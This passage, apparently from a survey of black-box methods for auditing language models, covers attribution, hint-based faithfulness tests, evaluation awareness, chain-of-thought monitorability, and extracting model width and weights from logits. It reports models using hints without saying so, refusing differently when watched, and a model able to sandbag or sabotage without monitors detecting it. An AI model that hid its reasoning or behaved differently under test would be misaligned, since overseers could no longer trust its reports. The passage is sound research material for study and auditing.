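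Whether such scores are unfaithful, as Trinh and colleagues call them, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone checking which passages support an answer shouldn't discard one because the model already knew its contents. But ContextCite was designed to find what caused the reply, and for that purpose a score of zero is correct, since deleting the passage would have changed nothing. Fine-tuning can also change which passages a model relies on, so some of the disagreement between the rankings may reflect a real change.

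### A case with an exact solution

An outside user can calculate exactly how each input feature affects the decision of a piecewise linear model. Such a model divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) recovers the formula for a region from the model's outputs alone.

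Within a region, the probabilities y of two classes, c and c′, satisfy

ln( y(c) / y(c′) ) = D · x + B,

where x is the input, D holds one weight for each of its d features, and B is a constant. That makes d + 1 unknowns. The method queries the original input and d + 1 random inputs near it, which gives one equation more than it needs, and it uses the extra equation as a check.

With a single feature, three inputs are enough. If the log ratio is 0.5 at x = 1.0 and 0.7 at x = 1.1, then D is 2 and B is −1.5, so the ratio at x = 1.2 should be 0.9. If it is 0.8 instead, the three inputs don't all lie in the same region, and the method repeats with inputs half as far away. Once all the equations are consistent, the solution is exact with probability 1. Cong and colleagues tested this on 784-pixel images, which require 786 inputs per round, and the method always finished in fewer than 20 rounds.

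This doesn't work for a large language model that returns only sampled text. The method requires changing inputs by tiny amounts, but text is made of discrete tokens. It also requires exact probabilities. An estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the extra equation would almost never hold. Even exact log-probabilities wouldn't be enough, because a standard transformer is not linear within regions. Its attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input.

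### From examples to a general description

An evaluator may want a general rule, such as "the model refuses requests that mention medication", instead of scores for one prompt. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Summarize and Score (SASC) that automates the search for such rules. It works on anything that takes in text and returns a number. The researchers applied it to components inside a small language model, but the number can also be the probability of an output token.

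SASC first runs every three-word phrase from a collection of texts through the system and ranks the phrases by the number it returns for each. A language model reads 30 of the top 50 phrases and proposes five descriptions of what they have in common. For each description, the model writes ten sentences that fit and ten that don't. SASC keeps the description for which the system's numbers differ most between the two groups.

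Singh and colleagues tried this on 54 artificial systems, each built to respond to a known theme. SASC recovered the theme 88 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent without the scoring step. When the phrases came from a collection on another subject, the figure fell to 67 percent. Some descriptions were too broad, such as "language" for a system that responded to ungrammatical text.

SASC describes only the inputs with the strongest responses, so a rule about medication could score well even if the model also refused many requests about tax. It also assumes that a short description exists, which may not be true of a system that responds to several unrelated things.

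Some newer tools, including Docent, separate proposing a hypothesis from checking it. Coding agents can now run entire prompt experiments, from forming the first hypothesis to comparing the results. Whether a person or an AI proposes the hypothesis, the evaluator should test it on new runs, because it will nearly always fit the runs it was based on.

### Prompts that nobody would write

Methods that delete text often produce prompts unlike any the model normally receives. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text places John in Boston and then Charlie in New York, and continues, "He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the method deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead. TokenSHAP deletes single words, which can remove a "not" or leave only fragments. If the model then outputs a clarifying question, the reply will differ greatly from the original, and the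 deleted word will look important.

The usual tests of attribution methods don't reveal this problem, because they also delete text. A method can do well on them by predicting how the model responds to prompts with missing text, even if the model handles normal prompts differently. Rezaee and colleagues also warn that masked prompts differ from those their first network learned from. They therefore collect the closed model's replies to masked prompts and continue training the network on them. This improves the network's predictions for masked prompts but doesn't make the prompts more natural.

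Replacing text is often better than deleting it because the prompt can stay realistic. For example, an evaluator could replace a hint that the answer is B with "My professor thinks the answer is C", which a student might well write. But the measured effect depends on the replacement. The original hint may raise the probability of B more when compared with a hint for C than when compared with a neutral sentence. The evaluator should therefore try several replacements and report what the original was compared with. Even fluent changes can affect the result in unintended ways, for instance by making the prompt look like a test.

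### From an effect to a mechanism

A careful experiment might show that the professor's opinion raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.9. This is causal evidence that the prompt affects the reply, which a judge model cannot provide by labelling motives in a transcript. But several internal mechanisms could produce the same rise. The model may defer to experts, repeat whichever letter appears near the word "answer", or check B because of the opinion and find that it is correct.

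These explanations predict different results for other prompts. For a question where B is correct, the predictions are:

| New prompt | Defers to experts | Repeats the letter | Checks the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor suggests C, which is wrong | C becomes more likely | C becomes more likely | Little change |
| A spam email says the answer is B | Little change | B becomes more likely | B becomes more likely |

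If C becomes more likely in the first test and the spam email has no effect in the second, deference is the best of the three explanations. The evaluator can then predict that the model will follow other experts, and test that prediction. But "defers to experts" describes only the model's behaviour. The model might represent how reliable each speaker is, or it might have learned separate responses to words such as "professor" and "doctor". More prompts could distinguish these two possibilities if the replies would differ in some cases, for instance when the speaker's profession was rare in the training data. But models with different internal mechanisms can give the same replies to every prompt, and prompting cannot distinguish those mechanisms.

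The prompt may also influence an answer through text the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a reply that gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The year comes from a document in the prompt. ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the birth year stays in the reply when the method deletes the document. The same can happen when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If evaluators can see that reasoning, they can also experiment on it by changing or resampling a step.

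## Can written reasoning and self-reports stand in for activations?

An evaluator might read "The professor suggests B, so B is probably right" in a model's chain of thought and conclude that the professor's opinion decided the answer. That conclusion depends on the text's faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the factors that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. For example, a model might choose B because of the professor's suggestion but write a paragraph of chemistry to support it.

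### Planting a hint

Without activations, researchers have no record of the computation to compare the text with, but they can plant a factor themselves. In the hint test, they run a question without a hint and then with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The score is

faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer with the hint acknowledged) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

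Runs in which the model keeps its original answer don't count, because the hint had no visible effect to report.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They added cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to hard reasoning tasks and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in those tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more but mentioned them under 2 percent of the time.

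Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Young also scored the cases by searching for phrases that suggest an acknowledgement and sending the unclear ones to a panel of three other models.

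| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

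The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The phrase search accepted wording such as "professor believes", while Sonnet had to decide whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but Sonnet judged that they acknowledged relying on the opinion only about half the time.

This makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 percent, nearly twice the earlier 39 percent. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model explain the gap.

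The test can also penalize a model for a switch that the hint did not cause. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times, but would have made 20 of those switches if the extra sentence had been neutral. A perfectly honest model would then score only 80 percent. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions the model had answered correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

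### Cues that arrive through a tool

In most hint tests the cue is in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's preference. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as Slack messages, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

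They also required the model to write that it was going to tailor its answer to the preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. If a model follows the preference in half of its answers and records that decision in 60 percent of those, then it follows the preference without recording that decision in 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20 percent, of all answers.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

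Some of the silent cases may be coincidences. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that picked sides at random would match the cue about half the time, and the models' answers matched it in 43 to 58 percent of cases. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without a cue. But if tool results influence the models less, more of the matches in that condition are coincidences, and in those cases the model made no decision to follow the cue that its reasoning could have recorded.

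### What does an unmentioned hint prove?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network combines many influences, and a short text has to leave some of them out. The three small models tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where it changed their answer. In many of those cases, however, the text still affected the answer. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent in one.

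Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k runs that followed the hint would mention it. For the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90 percent at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. They take the rise as a sign that when a run doesn't mention the hint, it is often because the written reasoning is incomplete.

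The result shows that a model can mention the hint, but the runs in which it doesn't still count as failures. If each run independently has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 percent. An evaluator who can rerun the prompt can benefit from the extra runs, but someone reading the only transcript of an incident would still miss the hint 87 percent of the time.

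When a chain of thought omits a hint that influenced the answer, it is not a full list of causes, but the steps the model wrote may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava find that an unmentioned hint can act partly through the chain of thought. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for answer B, which then makes B more likely.

A model can also make the opposite error and mention a hint that had no effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment that changed Gemma-3 12B's activations to encourage it to acknowledge a hint. Mentions of the hint rose from 47 to 54 percent, while use of the hint stayed at about 70 percent. An evaluator therefore has to measure use and acknowledgement separately.

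Even detailed reasoning may reveal little about a decision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two chains of thought were 96 percent as similar to each other as those from pairs with matching answers. Some similarity is expected because both discuss the same question, but only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

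### Resampling a single step

An evaluator who can make a model continue from a partly written chain of thought can test which sentences affect the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. To test a sentence, they cut the text just before it, had the model write the rest 100 times, and kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then restored the original sentence, had the model continue 100 times from there, and compared the final answers from the two sets.

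Let P(a) be the share of answer a with the sentence replaced and Q(a) its share with the original sentence. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

importance = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), with the sum running over all answers a.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model initially leans toward 20, since each of the five digits normally takes four bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, which sharply raises its chance of answering correctly. As an invented example, suppose the model answers 19 in 30 percent of runs without that sentence and 80 percent with it, and otherwise answers 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58, compared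 with 0 for a sentence that doesn't change how often the model gives each answer.

Across ten maths problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did arithmetic. The arithmetic may be essential, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the same arithmetic in every continuation. The method takes a lot of compute. Testing every sentence in an average chain of 144 sentences would take about 14,400 continuations and roughly 30 million tokens.

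An idea with a low score may still be important, because models often write a removed idea again a few sentences later, as *Thought Branches* (2025) points out. The paper's stricter measure compares the original with runs in which the idea never reappears.

Readers are also poor at guessing which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem in which the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. The second was worded similarly but led to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 percent. Language-model judges identified influential steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance possible with the data.

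Resampling gives causal evidence about the text, but not about the computation inside the network. It can show that a sentence about decimal conversion makes "19" more likely. It can't show how the model's layers use that sentence, or whether they already contained the answer when the model wrote it. Du and colleagues found that 61 percent of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step when a model used its thinking mode, compared with 24 percent when it did not. They conclude that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But its chance of success would also be high from the start if it needed the written steps and could reliably produce them.

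### When a prompt looks like a test

Safety evaluators especially want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Some models write remarks such as "this looks like a benchmark". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often.

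A lack of remarks about being evaluated is harder to interpret than their presence. Heidari and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of six open models, using pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe at the best layer distinguished ordinary chats from an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But a judge that read the models' replies to 1,000 of the test prompts found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. The probe also barely predicted which replies would contain such a sign.

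The models may have recognised the tests without writing that they had. The probe may also have responded partly to differences in style between casual chats and benchmark questions. Heidari and colleagues did find that pushing activations in the probe's direction made four models write more about being tested, so the direction has some connection with that idea. But this experiment doesn't show that recognising a test changed how the models behaved.

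*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a self-published post without peer review, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that safety researchers would review its reply. The same message made a Qwen3 model 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on these prompts. In two later samples with a broader mix of prompts, the shifts were in the same directions but only 5 to 7 points.

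In a second experiment, six models refused 7.5 to 13 points more often on prompts that people had labelled as evaluations than on prompts labelled as ordinary use. Evaluators can measure such shifts from replies alone, since two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not expose their reasoning. But the two sets of prompts also differ in length and format, and perhaps in how many of them deserve a refusal. Adding one sentence to otherwise identical prompts gives better causal evidence, although one early finding from this method, about the role of Qwen3's written reasoning, failed to replicate.

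To test methods of detecting silent recognition, researchers need cases where they know it is present. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to create them. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The one in this paper adds an arbitrary marker to its reply whenever it believes it is being evaluated, but never mentions the evaluation in words. Researchers can use the marker as a label, while a judge reading the text has no reason to connect it with testing. Researchers can use such a model to check whether a detection method works on a case they created, but not to estimate how often ordinary models recognise tests silently.

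### What providers return

All of these checks on reasoning need the text itself, which evaluators often can't get. In its developer guide from late 2026, OpenAI states that its interface does not return the raw reasoning of its commercial models. In some configurations, users get an encrypted copy that they can send back with the next request but can't read. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says users can see the reasoning only as a summary. Even the summary may be missing. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, the developer JD42 reported that one summary setting had stopped returning any text.

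Other closed models differ in whether they expose their reasoning. *The Prompt Is the Tell* used thinking text that Anthropic's interface returned for Claude Opus 4.7, but treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model with hidden reasoning. Open-weight models give the most complete view because users can run them on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that users can access the raw reasoning text of OpenAI's open models.

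The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A summary of the reasoning could also omit the hint, and an evaluator who sees only the summary can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

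### Is reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

A chain of thought can be useful for safety work without being a complete explanation. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are looking for. For example, a model might omit many of the influences on its plan to cheat but still write "I'll cheat", which is enough for a monitor to detect the plan.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that the new model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In some adversarial tests, it could underperform on purpose or carry out sabotage without the monitors detecting it. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

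Most of these findings come from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show Astra's ability to do so rather than its tendency to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and saw no evidence that it hid reasoning in coded text. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Outside evaluators who receive only summaries are in a weaker position than the monitors in these tests.

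### Asking a model about itself

An evaluator can also ask the model, "Would you have chosen B without the professor's opinion?" The answer is a self-report and can be wrong. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

A correct self-report also doesn't prove that a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own states that outsiders lack. Another model could often guess that a professor's opinion would affect the model's answer. To show privileged access, a model has to predict its own behavior better than other models can.

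Researchers can test whether a model's self-reports draw on information that its past answers don't contain. They collect the model's answers to a set of questions, then train both that model and a second model to predict them. Suppose that on 100 new questions the first model predicts its own answer correctly 80 times and the second predicts it correctly 70 times. If the second model had the same examples and is at least as capable, the gap suggests that the first has information the examples didn't contain. The gap doesn't show that the first model can accurately report why it gave an answer, because it may simply work out its answer to the question and report that.

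Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison from outputs to internals in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to take a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as input and describe what kind of text activates it. A judge compared the descriptions with existing labels. In a second test, the models described whole activation vectors and were scored on how well each description predicted when the vector would respond.

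| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Descriptions of new directions, out of 100 | Descriptions of whole activations, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |
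| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, since the model explained itself better than the larger or unrelated models. But its predecessor did about as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. The larger and unrelated models also needed an extra layer to translate the vectors into their format. When the researchers trained that layer beforehand, the 70-billion-parameter model's first score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, so part of its disadvantage came from the translation.

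The last row matters most to an evaluator who can only ask questions. Without training, the model described its own directions poorly, and the data used to train it came from activations. Li and colleagues also report signs of privileged access on a task that needs only text, in which the model predicts whether an answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. An evaluator with permission to fine-tune a model could build training data for this task from ordinary prompt experiments. The evaluator can easily check each prediction by rerunning the prompt without that part, and the result is better evidence than the prediction.

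### When a task forces the work into writing

Reasoning text is most trustworthy when the model could not do the task without it. In a model with 80 layers, each new token results from at most 80 layers of computation in sequence. Attention can bring in results from earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so it does not lengthen that sequence. If a calculation needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. A monitor can then detect some of the actual computation from the text.

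Du and colleagues cite earlier research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Their own results fit this. On difficult competition maths, nearly every response contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, and such responses were less common on easier problems. This doesn't prove that the models needed to write out their reasoning, since the likely answer also has more room to shift when a model is unsure.

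An evaluator can test whether a model needs written reasoning for a task by turning its reasoning off. If the model's success rate falls from 80 to 5 percent, it probably needs the written steps. This test isn't possible with every model, because OpenAI's interface rejects requests to turn off reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra.

The behaviour under investigation must also be difficult enough that the model has to reason about it in writing. An agent planning a long attack on a computer network may have to write down its plan. Following a professor's hint or giving a wrong answer on purpose takes far less computation, so a model can do either without mentioning it, even while writing out pages of maths. OpenAI similarly suggests, based on its findings on Astra, that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

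Finally, the argument depends on how much a model can compute between one written token and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once. Each extra pass lets the model do more steps of computation without writing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all.

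## How much of a model's inside can be reconstructed from its outputs?

Unlike its written reasoning, a model's output probabilities have a fixed relation to its activations. The model calculates these probabilities from its last activation vector by a known formula, so a user who collects enough of them can work backwards to a few facts about the model. Researchers have used this method to measure the width of closed models and recover most of the information in one weight matrix. The formula covers only the final step, and very different computations before that step can lead to the same probabilities.

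### Working back from the logits

A model computes its logits by multiplying its last activation vector h by a matrix W that has one row for each token. Suppose a tiny model has five tokens in its vocabulary and two numbers in h. Each row of W then also has two numbers. A token's logit is the first number in its row times the first number in h, plus the second times the second.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 0) |
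|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Sydney | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Melbourne | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Perth | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Hobart | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 | −5 |

A user who could see only the three columns of logits would find that the third is twice the first minus the second. For Hobart, 2 × (−1) − 3 = −5. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because every possible h is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The rank of a table is the number of columns left after removing those that are mixtures of the others. If Q is the table of logits and H the table of hidden vectors, then

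Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ the width of h.

The rank equals the width of h if the prompts are varied enough and W uses every dimension of h. Here the rank is 2, so the user learns that h has two numbers without seeing it. The argument also works with log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant in each column. The user can remove that constant by subtracting each column's average, and the rank is still no greater than the width.

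Two groups published this argument independently in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested it on six open models. Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. They therefore calculated singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values drop almost to zero. Five of the six estimates were within one of the true width. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 757, because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

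With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then measured the widths of five of its closed models, and OpenAI confirmed all five results. They published widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and withheld the figures for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) studied another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In nearly 6,000 outputs, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank. Most known models of this width have about 7 billion parameters, they added, so GPT-3.5 Turbo might use a similar number for each token.

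Each of these steps is less certain than the one before. The measured rank limits the width to at most about 4,650. The figure of 4,096 assumes that OpenAI chose a power of two, which it doesn't always do, as the width of 1,536 shows. The parameter count depends on that assumption and on the model having ordinary proportions.

### What the last layer gives away

The same table of logits also reveals much of W. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole matrix for ada and babbage for under $20, except for an unknown change of coordinates. The toy model shows what is missing. If someone doubled the first number in every row of W and halved the first number in every h, Melbourne's row would be (2, 1), the first h would be (1.5, 1), and the logit would still be 4. More generally, for any invertible matrix G,

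W × h = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h).

The user can find W × G but can't determine G. For a model with a width of 4,096, G has almost 17 million unknown entries. Some choices of G would not fit the rest of a real network, but Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs alone cannot identify the true W of a standard transformer.

The recovered matrix is also a small part of a large model. In Llama-3 70B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 8,192, W contains about 1.05 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 1.5 percent. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the earlier layers are not linear.

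A user who has W × G and the full log-probabilities for a new prompt can calculate the last activation vector in the same unknown coordinates. The unknown coordinates hardly matter for a linear probe, because changing them only changes the probe's weights. The user can therefore learn most of what someone with access to the activations could learn by probing the final layer at that position.

Even a few logits carry some of this information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probes that predict attributes of the input that the question did not ask about. The 66 to 82 highest final logits, depending on the model, held about as much information as the top two logits followed through every layer. Probes limited to the top 20 logits, which an ordinary interface can expose, were less accurate but still predicted many attributes better than chance, with as few as 100 data points. A probe's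 success doesn't show that the model used the information.

### How providers restricted log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. The method had been cheap because customers could see log-probabilities and use logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two, customers could find the scores of tokens that would normally be too unlikely to appear in the results.

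OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface in December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The changelog has no entry for the later restriction, but customers noticed it within days. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that since 3 March logit bias still affected which token the model produced but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to 4 March 2024 and found that the interface now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. The longer list helped ordinary evaluators, but the change to logit bias removed the essential tool for measuring a model's width.

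Newer models return less information. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum user quotes a GPT-5 series error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the settings for log-probabilities and logit bias. On Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1.

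Finlayson and colleagues had argued against such restrictions. They wrote that knowing a model's width does not let a competitor copy the model, whereas customers can use full outputs to check whether a provider has changed it. Their argument is convincing for the width, but full outputs also make it easier to train a copy of a model, and they acknowledge that their method makes this cheaper.

A provider can also return misleading numbers. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits to prevent accurate estimates of their rank while keeping the model useful. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding artificial dimensions to its last layer. An auditor who measures a closed model's width therefore has to trust that the provider hasn't disguised it.

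### Is it still the same model?

Evaluators usually need to know whether an interface serves the model its provider says it does, and whether that model has changed since they last tested it. The provider may have reduced the precision of the weights to save money (quantization), fine-tuned the model, or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-written.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two sets of replies. One set comes from a reference, such as a copy of the public weights, and the other from the interface. For any two replies to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sets is

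average k within the reference + average k within the interface − 2 × average k between them.

Suppose each reply is one token. The reference answers "Canberra" 90 percent of the time, the interface does so 70 percent of the time, and both otherwise answer "Sydney". Two reference replies match with probability 0.82, two interface replies with probability 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08; it would be 0 for identical models. To check whether chance could explain an observed distance, the evaluator can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two sets and recalculate the distance.

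Gao and colleagues tested the method on altered models, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt, or 250 replies from each model being compared.

| Change to the model | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|
| Quantization or a watermark | 77.4% (median) |
| Fine-tuning for 42 steps | More than 50% |
| A model from another family | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B in place of Llama-3.1 8B, or the reverse | 75% |

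The test was much weaker at detecting mild quantization, in which 16-bit weights replace 32-bit ones. It could detect fine-tuning on code from replies to encyclopedia text, which suggests that training on one subject slightly changes a model's replies on others.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, when a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 0.3 failures on average. Each check cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that Together did not know of the results before publication.)

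A failed test doesn't show what the provider changed or whether the change matters to users. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the original model's, which could be due to altered weights or different sampling settings. On programming tasks, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

Passing the test is also limited evidence that two models are the same. Suppose one model always answers either "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time, and another chooses each word independently. Both produce "yes" half the time at each position, so the distance between them is 0, even though the second model often contradicts itself and the first never does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a distance of 0 does not prove equality, but they chose this measure because it needs few samples. Measures that can detect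 every difference may need far more.

Later work applies such tests to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. It uses the official services as the reference, since nobody outside the companies has the weights, and applies Model Equality Testing to eight model configurations from three resellers. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on maths and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a reseller provides the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheaper test for such resellers.

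A dishonest provider might recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose queries are designed to avoid recognisable patterns. The auditor runs an authentic copy of the model and uses an evaluator to score, for example, 99 replies from the copy and one from the interface. If the models are the same, the interface's reply should be equally likely to rank in any of the 100 places. If its replies rank near the top or bottom too often over many prompts, the two models differ. The method detected quantization, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution with fewer queries than earlier tests.

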